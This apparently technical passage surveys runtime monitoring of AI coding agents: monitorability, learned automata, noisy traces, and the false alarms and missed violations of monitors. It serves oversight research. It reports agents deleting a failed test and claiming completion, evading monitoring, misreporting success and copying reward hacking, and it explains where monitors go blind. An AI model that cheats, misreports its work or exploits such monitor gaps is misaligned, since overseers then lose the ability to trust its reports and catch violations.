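Amjad and colleagues give "every request is eventually answered" as an example of a property for which a monitor is never useful. After any finite trace, the property fails if only requests follow and holds if only answers follow, so no finite trace is good or bad, and all of them are ugly. "Every request is answered within ten steps" does have bad prefixes, because ten steps without an answer violate it. But someone has to choose the deadline, and a correct answer that arrives late becomes a violation.

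### Classical and weak monitorability

Under the classical definition, a property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. A property is weakly monitorable if at least one finite trace is good or bad. The table applies both definitions to five properties, without any assumptions about the agent:

| Property | Verdicts the monitor can reach | Classical | Weak |
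| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deployment without a test since the last edit | false | yes | yes |
| The agent eventually deploys | true | yes | yes |
| The agent only edits until it first runs the tests, which it eventually does | true, false | yes | yes |
| The second event is a test, or the agent runs the tests infinitely often | true | no | yes |
| Every request is eventually answered | none | no | no |

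All safety properties are monitorable in the classical sense, and so are their duals, the properties that a finite trace can confirm. Bollig gives "*p* happens eventually, or *r* holds forever" as an example of a property that is of neither kind.

A property is monitorable if a verdict remains possible, even if none is ever reached. For example, an agent that edits forever never triggers a verdict for the third property in the table. Amjad and colleagues call a property strongly monitorable if every infinite trace produces a verdict at some finite point. This small class contains only safety properties whose negations are also safety properties, such as "the second event is a test".

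A property can also be monitorable under the classical definition when a monitor can check only part of it. Suppose an operator requires that the agent never deploy untested code and that it answer every request. The combined property is monitorable because an untested deployment could always violate it next, but the monitor will never detect a neglected request. The operator would do better to assess the two requirements separately.

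Chen and colleagues address part of this problem by computing which verdicts are still reachable, both for the property as a whole and for each state of its monitor. This catches some specification errors. For example, if a developer puts an unnecessary "always" in front of a requirement about a single event, the property may become one that can fail but can never be confirmed. The property is monitorable with or without the "always", so the classical test doesn't catch the mistake. The analysis of each state also shows when software can discard a monitor because no verdict remains possible.

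Some properties that fail the classical test are still worth monitoring. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. The rover must read low radiation until it gets a high or medium reading. After a high reading, it must eventually move to decontamination, and after a medium reading, it must keep inspecting the tanks forever. The monitor can confirm the move to decontamination, and it can report a violation if an event outside these patterns interrupts the low readings. Only the medium reading leads to an ugly prefix, because no finite trace can show that inspections will continue forever.

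Ferrando and Cardoso therefore add a fourth verdict, "give up", which the monitor returns after an ugly prefix. The operator then knows that this requirement is no longer being checked and can free the monitor's memory. A simple search of the finished monitor finds every question-mark state from which no true or false state is reachable, and these become "give up" states.

The standard way to construct a monitor starts with two automata over infinite traces, one for the property and one for its negation. The construction marks the states from which each automaton can still accept some continuation, then converts both into deterministic finite automata, which the monitor runs side by side. The verdict is false when the automaton for the property has no acceptable continuation left, and true when the automaton for the negation has none. The monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length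 of the formula, though the formulas people write tend to be short.

### Adding a model of the system

The verdicts so far depend on every continuation, including ones the agent would never produce. If a model of the agent is available, the monitor can ignore those. In Bollig's general definition, the verdict is true if the property holds on every execution that the model allows and that agrees with the observations, and false if it fails on all of them. The classical setting is the special case where the model allows every execution and the monitor observes everything.

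Even a weak model can make a property decidable. Take the property "every request is eventually answered", and suppose the model includes only the fact that "done" is followed by nothing but more "done". Any unfinished run can reach "done", and the monitor can then determine whether a request is still open. This makes the property monitorable in the classical sense. However, the verdict comes after the agent has stopped, so it is useful for an audit but too late for an intervention.

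Ferrando and Cardoso note that a model can also make a monitorable property unmonitorable. The property "every request is eventually answered, or the operator cancels the session" is monitorable because a cancellation could always settle it. If the model rules out cancellations, only "every request is eventually answered" remains, which a monitor cannot decide. The model does not make any individual verdict less informative, but it removes the only continuations that could have produced one.

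Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) show in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* how assumptions can let a monitor decide properties with time limits sooner. One of their properties requires an event *a* within the first 10 time units and no event *b* within the first 20. Without assumptions, a monitor cannot confirm it until after time 20, because a *b* could still occur. The monitor can sometimes confirm it earlier under the assumption that no *b* occurs in the first time unit or within 10 units after any *a*. For example, if one *a* has occurred by time 10 and another occurs at time 12, with no *b* so far, the monitor can return true at time 12 because the second *a* rules out any *b* until time 22.

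The assumption can even let the monitor reach a verdict about an event it cannot observe. Suppose the monitor has no sensor for *b* but detects an *a* at time 0, another between times 6 and 7, and a third between times 15 and 16. The three protected periods overlap and together cover the first 20 time units, so the monitor can return true at time 16. Cimatti and colleagues implemented the method on top of UPPAAL, a verification tool for timed automata.

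They also use a fourth verdict, "out of model", for observations that no execution of the model can explain. A deviation monitor raises its alarm on these same observations. For example, the model could be the prefix tree of the coding agent's two recorded runs, with "done" appended to each run. Both runs obey the deployment rule, so the verdict on the rule is "true" before the first event. If the agent then produces (edit, review, deploy), the verdict changes to "out of model" at the deployment. The monitor detects the deviation but not that the agent broke the rule.

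The last-event automaton accepts this trace, so a monitor that combines it with the rule returns false at the deployment. The learned model adds nothing here, because the handwritten three-state automaton would have returned the same verdict at the same moment. A learned model is useful when it allows the monitor to reach a verdict earlier or with fewer observations.

### What happens when the model is wrong

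The reliability of an earlier verdict depends on the model. Let *R* be the set of executions that the real agent can produce and *M* the set that the model allows. After a trace *u*, the monitor checks the executions in *M* that begin with *u*. If there are none, it returns "out of model". Otherwise, it returns false if all of them violate the property and true if all of them satisfy it.

Suppose first that *M* is an over-approximation, so that *R* ⊆ *M*. The agent's actual execution begins with *u* and belongs to *R*, so it is among the executions the monitor considers. If all of those violate the property, so does the actual one, and the verdict "false" is correct. The same argument works for "true". The verdict "out of model" can occur only if *M* is not an over-approximation, because otherwise *M* contains the actual execution.

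Enlarging *M* leads to fewer definite verdicts, because it can only add to the executions that have to agree. Cimatti and colleagues prove in general, for their timed setting, that a more restrictive assumption always gives a verdict that is at least as specific, where a question mark is the least specific verdict and "out of model" the most. At the extreme, *M* allows every execution and the method reduces to classical monitoring, which still catches every untested deployment as it happens but never predicts one.

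If *M* is an under-approximation, it omits some of the agent's possible executions. By the lemma, the monitor then reaches definite verdicts at least as early as it would with a complete model. But a verdict may be wrong if the actual execution is one that *M* omits, because the verdict is based only on the executions that *M* includes.

In a model where the coding agent always deploys immediately after a review, every execution that begins with (edit, review) contains an untested deployment. The monitor therefore returns false after the review, one event before the violation. If the model is right, the operator can still block the deployment. But the real agent may sometimes return to editing after a review, then test, review and deploy within the rules, in which case the warning was a false alarm. An over-approximation that allowed an edit after the review would have left the verdict open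 until the deployment.

An under-approximation can also cause a missed violation. The prefix tree gave the verdict true before the agent had done anything. Discarding a monitor once its verdict is final is reasonable if the model is complete, but software that does so would discard this one at the start, and the later untested deployment would go undetected.

With full observation and an automaton in which every state accepts, a wrong verdict eventually changes to "out of model", because the agent's trace leaves the automaton at some finite point. In the example above, this happens at the edit after the review. The change cannot undo the false alarm, but it shows that the model caused it. With partial observation, the verdict may never change, because an execution outside the model can produce the same observations as one inside it.

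Automata learned from logs, such as the last-event automaton, usually include some runs the agent cannot produce and omit some that it can, so neither half of the argument covers them. The guarantee requires a model that contains every run the agent *could* produce, and a finite log is not enough to prove that a model does.

### Faults the monitor cannot see

In the earlier example, the symbol "test" covered both a full test suite and an empty one, so the trace does not directly show the fault of running an empty suite. A monitor may still be able to infer the fault from what follows in the trace. The theory of diagnosability describes when this is possible.

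Bollig gives four small systems. Each can emit *p* forever without any fault. Each can also suffer one hidden error, and they differ only in what the monitor then sees:

| System | Observations if the error occurs | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S₁ | *p* at the error and one step later, then *r* forever | two steps after the error |
| S₂ | *p* forever | never |
| S₃ | a blank step at the error, then *p* forever | immediately |
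| S₄ | *p* for any finite number of steps, then *r* forever | always, but with no limit on the delay |

In S₄ the *r* always comes, so the monitor eventually detects every error. But for any proposed delay, say 1,000 steps, some faulty execution shows 1,000 more *p*'s after the error and up to that point looks the same as a healthy one. An operator who has to stop the system within a fixed time therefore cannot rely on such a monitor.

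In S₃, the monitor can detect the error only because it registers that a step passed with nothing observable. Many agent logs record events without a regular clock. In such a log, the blank step would disappear, leaving the same endless sequence of *p*'s as in S₂.

A system is diagnosable with delay *D* if, *D* steps after any error, every execution consistent with the observations contains an error. This fails exactly when two executions produce the same observations up to some point, one with an error at least *D* steps old and the other with none. A monitor receives identical input from both executions, so it must either fail to detect the error within *D* steps or raise a false alarm. If no such pair exists, a monitor can detect every error within *D* steps without false alarms. Deciding whether such a pair exists takes polynomial time.

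Bollig notes that for automata in which every state accepts, eventual detection implies detection within a fixed delay. This implication does not hold for S₄ because its definition requires *r* to occur eventually, which such automata cannot express. An automaton extracted from S₄'s traces with every state accepting would allow *p* to repeat forever after the error. In that automaton, the error would not be diagnosable at all, although it always is in the real system.

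Monitoring is harder when several monitors each have only a partial view. Suppose each error sends a signal to one of two monitors, unpredictably, and healthy operation sends none. One of the monitors will detect every error, but a monitor that has received no signal cannot confirm that no error occurred, because the other might have received one. A single monitor that can detect every error within *D* steps can also confirm after *D* steps that there was no error. With two monitors, someone has to combine their reports to confirm this.

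### Missing and unreliable events

The trace a monitor reads may contain errors. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) introduces a logic for reasoning about four kinds of error: repeated events, lost events, neighbouring events in the wrong order, and events that change into other events. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and drones whose dropped telemetry forces engineers to tune monitors by hand. They want to characterise which properties are immune to a given kind of noise, and when a verdict from a noisy channel is trustworthy.

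For the deployment rule one can work out the answers by hand, with one safe run and one unsafe run:

| Noise | Safe run (edit, test, deploy) | Unsafe run (edit, test, edit, deploy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | verdict unchanged | verdict unchanged |
| Loss | without the test: false alarm | without the second edit: missed violation |
| Wrong order | first two events swapped: false alarm | middle two events swapped: missed violation |
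| Change | test becomes review: false alarm | second edit becomes review: missed violation |

Repetition is the only kind of noise that cannot change the monitor's verdict on this rule. An abstraction function introduces another kind when it assigns a message to the wrong symbol, so even a correct automaton for a correctly stated rule can raise false alarms and miss violations.

If a monitor knows which reading is missing, it can often still reach a verdict. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) gives the example of a monitor that checks whether the last three readings of a processor's load add up to no more than 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that keeps only upper and lower limits on the running total, adding each new reading and subtracting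 the one that drops out, gets a range from 12 to 20 and can't reach a verdict. If the monitor instead keeps the missing reading as an unknown *x*, it gets *x* + 4 + 5 + 7 − *x* = 16, which is a definite violation.

The unknown values a monitor must track can accumulate as the trace grows. Kallwies and colleagues prove that constant memory is enough if all the data are yes-or-no values, or if they are all numbers in linear equations. If a specification mixes the two, a monitor that loses no precision may need memory that grows with the length of the trace.

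### Telling two hidden Markov chains apart

When behaviour is random, a single trace rarely proves a fault, but it can make one overwhelmingly likely. In *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, Kiefer and Sistla (2016) consider a monitor that knows two hidden Markov models, one faulty and one healthy, and must work out which of them produced a single sequence of observations. The two models are distinguishable if, for every error bound ε > 0, some monitor raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − ε on the faulty model and at most ε on the healthy one.

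Kiefer and Sistla prove that the models are distinguishable exactly when the total variation distance between them is 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of infinite observation sequences. If a monitor has error ε, the two models' probabilities for the set of sequences on which it raises an alarm differ by at least 1 − 2ε, so the distance must be 1 if such monitors exist for arbitrarily small ε. Conversely, if the distance is 1, some set of infinite sequences has probability 1 under the faulty model and 0 under the healthy one, and finite prefixes can approximate this set arbitrarily closely. Earlier work had shown how to test this condition in polynomial time by solving one linear program for each state of one of the models.

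A smaller distance limits every possible monitor. A monitor raises its alarm on some set of sequences, so its expected recall minus its expected false-alarm rate cannot exceed the distance. Suppose the faulty model starts with an edit with probability 2/3 and the healthy one with probability 1/3, and the two behave identically after that. The distance is 1/3. A monitor that raises an alarm on an initial edit has 67% recall and a 33% false-alarm rate, and observing more events would not widen the gap.

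Kiefer and Sistla construct two monitors for distinguishable models. Both track the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations under the healthy model divided by their probability under the faulty one.

The first monitor has a two-sided error. It reads a fixed number of observations and picks the more likely model. Suppose a healthy version of the coding agent goes back to editing after 40% of its reviews and a faulty version after 60%, independently each time. The monitor then only has to check which outcome is more common, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 230 reviews are enough to keep the error below 1%. Reducing the error to 0.01% takes only twice as many, because the number grows with log(1/ε). Smaller differences in behaviour require far more reviews, because the number grows with the inverse square of the difference. If the rates are 49% and 51%, the monitor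 needs about 23,000 for an error of 1%.

The general guarantee is much looser than this. For the 40% and 60% models, Kiefer and Sistla's formula requires about 38,000 observations for a 1% error, using a constant they give for an example of this form. In the general case, a single observation can change the likelihood ratio by an arbitrarily large factor, which rules out the usual error analysis. Kiefer and Sistla therefore first analyse a different monitor, whose score changes by at most one at each step, and then prove that the likelihood monitor is almost as good or better.

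Their second monitor has a one-sided error and fits safety monitoring better. It has no fixed stopping point and raises an alarm as soon as the likelihood ratio of the healthy model to the faulty one falls to a threshold ε. On the faulty model, it eventually raises an alarm with probability 1, after an expected number of observations that again grows with log(1/ε). On the healthy model, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most ε, because every sequence that sets off the alarm is at most ε times as likely under the healthy model as under the faulty one. Summed over all these sequences, the probability under the healthy model is at most ε times the probability under the faulty model, which is at most 1.

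With the 40% and 60% agents, ε = 1% and a check after every review, the monitor raises an alarm when returns to editing outnumber the other outcomes by 12. The faulty agent reaches this point after 60 reviews on average. The probability that the healthy agent ever reaches it is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. This false-alarm rate covers the agent's entire lifetime, whereas most are per event or per run and add up over a long deployment.

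### Correct and faulty behaviour of one system

In practice there is usually one system that may or may not go wrong. Kiefer and Sistla reduce this case to the previous one. Every run of a finite Markov chain ends up, with probability 1, in a group of states that it never leaves. Each group has a label, good or bad. From the labelled model one can compute, in polynomial time, one hidden Markov model of the runs that end badly and another of the runs that end well. The system is monitorable, here in the probabilistic sense, exactly when these two models are distinguishable, so one can decide monitorability in polynomial time too. An earlier paper that Sistla co-wrote wrongly claimed that the problem is undecidable for finite-state systems.

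The set-up requires both good and bad runs to have positive probability. If an agent works forever and always has some chance of violating the rule on a later task, then in a finite-state model it will almost surely violate the rule eventually, so good runs, the only ones that can trigger false alarms, have probability zero. The method is better suited to lasting conditions, such as a corrupted component that some runs have and others don't.

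The guarantee also covers whether an alarm comes and how soon on average, but not whether it comes before the harm. If the faulty coding agent deploys untested code after its tenth review, an alarm after 60 reviews correctly identifies the agent as faulty but comes too late to prevent the deployment.

These probabilities assume that one of the two models is true, just as the earlier verdicts assumed a true model of what the agent can do. Small errors in the model can greatly change the probability of a false alarm. Suppose the healthy agent returns to editing after 45% of its reviews instead of 40%, and the monitor is unchanged. The probability of a false alarm is then (0.45/0.55)¹², or 9%, more than ten times the probability calculated from the model. If the true rate is 50%, the count of returns minus other outcomes has no drift and eventually reaches 12 with probability 1, so every healthy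 agent that runs for long enough will set off a false alarm.

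## Theory: how errors in the automaton become false alarms and missed violations

In the last example, a small error in a known model multiplied the false alarms. An automaton learned from logs usually contains larger errors, and they have five main sources:

| Source of error | Effect on a deviation monitor | Effect on a risk monitor | Do more traces help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too few traces | False alarms on harmless new behaviour | Estimates too high or too low | Yes |
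| Alphabet or states too coarse | Missed violations | Estimates that average over safe and dangerous situations, so either error | No |
| Memory that no finite automaton holds | Missed violations or false alarms, depending on what the automaton merges | Either error | Only up to a point |
| Violations in the training traces | Missed violations | Estimates too low if nobody labelled the violations | No |
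| Change in the agent or its surroundings | False alarms on new habits, missed violations where old habits have become dangerous | Outdated estimates | Only traces from after the change |

### Coarse states and missing traces in one example

Three runs of the coding agent show how coarse states and missing traces interact. The first is the untested deployment from earlier, (edit, review, deploy), the only one of the three that breaks the rule. The second, also from earlier, is the run without a review, (edit, test, deploy). In the third, the reviewer asks for changes, so the agent edits and tests again: (edit, test, review, edit, test, review, deploy).

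The table gives the result for automata learned from the two original runs. They differ only in what a state records.

| What a state records | Untested deployment | No review | Second round of edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last event | missed violation | false alarm | accepted |
| Whole history (prefix tree) | correct alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
| Last two events | correct alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
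| Whether the tests have run since the last edit | correct alarm | accepted | false alarm |
| The same, with one more run in the logs | correct alarm | accepted | accepted |

An automaton whose states record the last two events distinguishes a review after an edit from a review after a test, so it flags the untested deployment. But in the logs only a deployment follows (test, review), so the second round of edits sets off a false alarm. This automaton accepts exactly the same traces as the prefix tree, which means that the extra memory has limited it to the runs already in the logs.

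An automaton that stores only the bit the rule depends on accepts the run that has no review, because the logs contain deployments with the bit set. It still raises a false alarm on the second round of edits, because neither logged run contains an edit with the bit set. If the logs also include a safe run with such an edit, for example (edit, test, edit, test, review, deploy), where the tests fail the first time, the automaton gets all three runs right. Adding the same run to the logs of the other three automata changes none of their results.

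The same false alarm can have different causes. The one-bit automaton raised it because of a gap in the data, which one more run filled. The two-event automaton distinguishes an edit after a test from an edit after a review, even though the difference is irrelevant to the rule, so it would need examples of both.

Suppose an agent must test its latest edit before deploying. The monitor needs one bit to record whether it has done so, and storing a longer window of recent events can't replace that bit. An automaton that stores only the last *k* events is in the same state after an edit and *k* reviews as after an edit, a test and *k* reviews. If it allows a deployment from that state, it misses a violation in the first case, and if it doesn't, it raises a false alarm in the second.

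Cho and colleagues tested a case similar to a missed violation. They deleted single events from agent runs that they had kept out of training, which produces traces like those of an agent that skips a required step, and replayed the shortened runs on their last-event automata. The automata rejected 97% and 98% of the shortened runs in two collections from coding agents, but only 61% in a collection from telecom customer service. These figures measure strictness rather than recall, because many deletions are harmless. For example, deleting the last event leaves the beginning of a normal run.

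The alphabet can hide a violation however the states are chosen. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a report from the research organisation Transluce, describes a coding agent that had to convert a set of integration tests. The agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then declared the conversion complete. A monitor using the four-word alphabet would record that deletion as an ordinary edit.

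Coarse states cause a different problem for a risk monitor, because its estimate is an average over all the histories that a state merges. Suppose 90% of reviews follow a test and carry no risk, while the other 10% lead to an untested deployment half the time. If the automaton has a single state for all reviews, that state's risk is 5%. A monitor with a 10% threshold then gives no warning before any of the violations, while one with a 4% threshold raises an alarm at every review, and 95% of those alarms are false. Collecting more traces would not help, because it would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

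Some published risk estimates look like averages of this kind. Wang and Sun's *Pro²Guard* (2025), an earlier version of *ProbGuard*, lists learned collision risks for a self-driving car in one scenario. The risk is 47% when the car is almost standing still and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, 42% when it is moving with none ahead, and 57% when it is moving with a priority vehicle ahead. A threshold of 30% would set off an alarm in all three states, including the one in which the car is barely moving and has nothing to yield to, while a threshold of 60% would set off no alarm in any of them.

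### How many runs are enough?

For last-event automata, Cho and colleagues derive the number of runs that will probably reveal every transition. Suppose there are *r* possible transitions, and each appears in a run with probability at least *p*_min. If the runs are independent, the probability that *N* runs all lack a given transition is at most (1 − *p*_min)^*N*, which is no more than e^(−*N p*_min). Summed over all transitions, the probability that any is missing is at most *r* e^(−*N p*_min). This is at most δ when

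*N* ≥ (1/*p*_min) ln(*r*/δ).

One of their coding-agent automata has 51 transitions. With *p*_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 693 runs.

Even 693 runs can miss rare transitions. A transition that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has a 93% chance of being absent from all of them, and we cannot tell from the logs how rare the rarest missing transition is. The formula also assumes that one sighting is enough, but the full algorithm drops most transitions that it has seen only once. If each transition has to appear in two different runs, the required number rises to about 920. Real runs are also not independent, and Cho and colleagues found that this dependence raises the required number by about 11% on average.

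A weaker guarantee does not require *p*_min. If a transition appears in a run with probability *p*, the chance that it is absent from the first *N* runs and present in the next is *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*, which is at most about 1/(e*N*) for any *p*. With 51 transitions and 693 logged runs, the next run therefore contains a new transition with probability at most 2.7%, averaged over possible sets of logs. If the monitor keeps every transition in the logs and the agent continues to behave as it did in them, the same limit applies to the share of runs that set off an alarm.

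Both guarantees concern the last-event automaton, which may be a poor model of the agent. Cho and colleagues cite a theorem by E. Mark Gold (1967) to explain why a learner cannot, in general, identify the true automaton from positive examples. In Gold's setting, the learner receives accepted traces one at a time, and every accepted trace eventually appears. The learner guesses an automaton after each trace, and succeeds if from some point on its guess is correct and never changes. No single learner succeeds on every set of traces that a finite automaton can describe.

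The coding agent is enough to prove this. Suppose the agent either goes through at most *n* rounds of review before it deploys, for some unknown *n*, or has no limit. Suppose also that a learner succeeds for every finite limit. We can show the learner runs with at most one round until it guesses a limit of one, then include runs with two rounds until it guesses two, and so on. Every number of rounds eventually appears, so the sequence is a fair presentation of the agent without a limit, but the learner keeps changing its guess and fails.

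Guessing too low a limit on repeated reviews makes the monitor raise false alarms on longer runs, while guessing that there is no limit makes it raise no alarm when an agent gets stuck in an endless loop of reviews.

The 693-run bound is consistent with Gold's theorem because the learner is restricted to a small class, the last-event automata. A fixed alphabet allows only finitely many of these, and a learner that keeps adding the transitions it observes will eventually have the right one. But the restriction excludes the deployment rule. Labelled violations and membership queries also get around the theorem because they supply negative information, and Alergia gets around it by using frequencies.

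### Memory that no finite automaton holds

So far, some finite automaton would have been correct. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, ask when such an automaton exists, and answer by looking at the memory that an agent's software lets it keep between steps:

- If the memory has a fixed limit, a finite automaton can describe the agent's possible traces.
- If the agent keeps a stack without a size limit, as when each subtask returns to the task that started it, the traces form a context-free set, which requires an automaton with a stack.
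- If the agent can write files or notes without limit and reread them in any order, the traces can form any set that a computer program can list. No general procedure can then decide whether the agent can reach an unsafe state.

A finite automaton cannot keep track of a stack of unbounded depth, so a monitor built from one makes errors on rules that depend on that depth. Suppose the coding agent can open and close subtasks, and a new rule forbids it to deploy while any subtask is open. An automaton with *n* states cannot distinguish all the numbers of open subtasks from 0 to *n*, so two of them, *i* and a larger number *j*, lead to the same state. If the agent then closes *i* subtasks and deploys, the deployment is safe if *i* were open and a violation if *j* were open. The automaton treats both cases the same way, so the monitor either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the violation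 in the second. Adding a counter of open subtasks to the monitor would fix this.

Real agents do have limits, such as caps on steps, storage and the length of text that a language model can take in. Koohestani and colleagues note that explicit bounds like these make the system finite again. This helps little in practice, because even a 100-bit notepad has about 10³⁰ possible contents, and no log will cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

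How much of the agent's memory a monitor has to track depends on what it checks. A monitor for the deployment rule needs only one bit of state, even if the agent keeps unlimited notes. A deviation monitor has to model whatever influences the agent's next action, so it can't ignore the notes.

The result for bounded memory requires a condition that Koohestani and colleagues call "exact for control", which means that any two situations in the same abstract state must permit the same next moves. They also assume that the agent gives every permitted move a nonzero probability. For many language-model agents, these assumptions lead to a useless automaton. If the software allows any tool call at any time, an automaton with one state, where every event loops back to that state, satisfies the condition and accepts every trace. This automaton correctly describes what the agent can do, but a useful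 deviation monitor has to model what the agent *usually* does, so it will raise false alarms whenever the agent does something unusual but harmless.

When several agents share memory, monitors that watch each agent separately can miss violations. Koohestani and colleagues show that agents with finite memory can together have the power of a general-purpose computer if they share an unlimited store, but even a small store is enough to cause missed violations. Suppose one coding agent edits and tests a program, a second agent edits the same program, and the first then deploys it. The first agent's trace is (edit, test, deploy) and the second's is (edit). Each trace obeys the deployment rule, but the deployed version is untested.

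### Violations in the logs

The 693-run bound applies to unsafe transitions as well as safe ones. If an agent makes an unsafe transition in at least 1% of its runs, 693 runs will probably include it, and the extracted automaton will accept it as normal. Collecting more runs makes this more likely, so extra data can cause missed violations even as it reduces false alarms.

Rates of this size occur in practice. Zhang examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misreporting of success, each in around 2% of sessions. At these rates, 693 sessions would contain about 14 cases of each. Dropping transitions that occur only once does not remove behaviour this common. A higher cut-off would remove more of the bad behaviour, but also more of the rare, legitimate behaviour, and each legitimate transition removed is a source of false alarms.

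A risk monitor, by contrast, can estimate the probability of a violation only if its training data contains violations. Its estimates will be too low if some of them go unnoticed. If the people or programs that label the runs catch only half of the violations, a true risk of 20% looks like 10%, and that error alone may keep the estimate below the monitor's threshold.

### Change after training

Even perfect logs record only past behaviour, so an automaton extracted from them can become outdated. The abstraction function that Cho and colleagues use turns a tool's name into a symbol, so a developer who renames a common tool will set off a false alarm in every run that uses it.

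Replacing the language model does less damage, at least in the customer-service data. Automata built from one model's runs had an average replay fitness of 0.96 to 0.99 on other models' runs. But a single unknown event is enough to trigger an alarm. A run's fitness cannot fall below 0, so an average of 0.962 means that at least 3.8% of runs contained a deviation, and the true share is probably higher.

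Changes in an agent's surroundings can be harder to notice. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading language models. The agents copied cheating from one another. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A risk estimate learned from agents without a cheating neighbour would be 42 percentage points too low for an agent with one, even though the model and its tools are the same. A deviation monitor might also miss the cheating, because a cheat that consists of ordinary edits that pass the visible tests can leave a trace that looks just like an honest one.

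### What random tests can guarantee

Active learning has its own "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final automaton disagrees with its target on at most a fraction ε of traces *drawn from the same distribution as the tests*.

The earlier figure of 300 random traces applies to a single proposed automaton, but L* proposes several in turn, and each could pass the tests by luck. The standard solution is to test the *i*-th proposal on (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2) traces. The chances of a lucky pass are then at most δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which add up to no more than δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first proposal needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993. *Regular inference on artificial neural networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) used this approach to extract automata from neural networks.

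The condition about the distribution matters because an automaton can pass the tests and still fail on real runs. Suppose the coding agent's only possible runs are the two in its logs, and the tests are random six-event traces in which all four events are equally likely. Only one of the 4,096 possible traces is a real run. An automaton that rejects every six-event trace is wrong on 0.02% of the tests and will almost certainly pass, but as a deviation monitor it would raise a false alarm on every real run of that length.

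Testing on the agent's own runs quickly reveals the flaw in this automaton, but this test has the opposite weakness. The automaton should accept every test trace, so one that accepts everything gets a perfect score even though it never raises an alarm. Measuring missed violations requires a realistic sample of violations, which is usually unavailable for a new agent.

### Safety margins for estimated risk

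A risk monitor should have a guarantee that limits the error in its risk estimate. Wang and Sun define a learned Markov chain as (ε, δ)-PAC-correct if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is within ε of the true value. They require a minimum number of recorded exits from every state, calculated with a formula from earlier work. Their example has ten states, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. A state with 400 recorded exits, 20% of which go to its most common successor, needs about 1,087 exits. The definition assumes that the states are correct and that the designers know which transitions are possible.

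If an estimate is always within ε of the true risk, an operator who wants an alarm whenever the true risk is at least θ can set the alarm level at θ − ε. The monitor then misses no such case, because a true risk of at least θ gives an estimate of at least θ − ε. Unnecessary alarms can occur only when the true risk is between θ − 2ε and θ, because a true risk below θ − 2ε gives an estimate below θ − ε. With θ = 10% and ε = 2%, for example, the monitor raises an alarm when the estimate is at least 8%, and any unnecessary alarms come from situations with a true risk of 6% to 10%.

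The margin is useful only if ε is well below θ. Wang and Sun illustrate their safety property with a threshold of 5% and their sampling formula with an error of 5 percentage points. With these values, the alarm level would be zero and the monitor would raise an alarm in every state. Some methods learn a range for each transition probability instead of a single number, which lets the margin vary from state to state.

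"Misses nothing" here means that the monitor flags every run whose true risk exceeds the threshold, not every run that ends in a violation. If 1,000 runs never exceed a true risk of 4% and 40 of them end in a violation, a monitor with a threshold of 10% meets this guarantee but still misses all 40 violations.

Errors also accumulate over time. Suppose the learned next-state probabilities are off by at most ε in total variation distance in every state. One can then run the learned and true chains side by side so that they diverge with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that they diverge within *h* steps is then at most *h*ε, which also bounds the error in the estimated chance of a violation over those steps. To guarantee an error within 5 percentage points over ten steps, ε must be at most half a point. In Wang and Sun's example, reducing ε to 0.005 raises the required number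 of exits from 1,087 to about 98,500.

The formula can fail for Wang and Sun's property, which has no time limit. Suppose that at each step an agent finishes safely with probability 1%, commits a violation with probability 1%, and otherwise carries on. Its true risk of eventually committing a violation is 50%. For three states and the same ε and δ, the formula requires only a little over 200 recorded steps, which contain on average two safe endings and two violations. But if there are four endings in total, half the time they split three to one, and the estimated risk before smoothing is then 25% or 75%. The formula keeps each transition probability accurate to within 5 percentage points, which is not enough when the risk depends on the ratio of two small probabilities.

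Splitting states can reduce averaging errors, but it increases statistical errors. Cho and colleagues show that the error in a state's next-event probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to that state. If a designer splits a state into two that are visited equally often, each has about 1.4 times the original error. The error is largest in rarely visited states, where danger is often found.

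### Base rates

Whether an operator can tolerate a given false-alarm rate depends on how often the agent misbehaves, which varies widely between agents. Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

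Suppose a monitor detects 90% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. If *b* is the share of bad runs, its precision is

0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)).

The monitor detects about 90% of bad runs and raises false alarms on about 5% of good ones, but its precision depends on how often the agent misbehaves. Out of 1,000 runs by the agent that cheats least, 8 are bad. The monitor detects about 7 of them and raises about 50 false alarms, so its precision is 13%. For the agent that cheats most, 628 of 1,000 runs are bad, and the monitor detects 565 of them with 19 false alarms, for a precision of 97%. Zhang found a rate of 2% for each kind of severe misbehaviour in real sessions, and at that rate the monitor's precision would be 27%.

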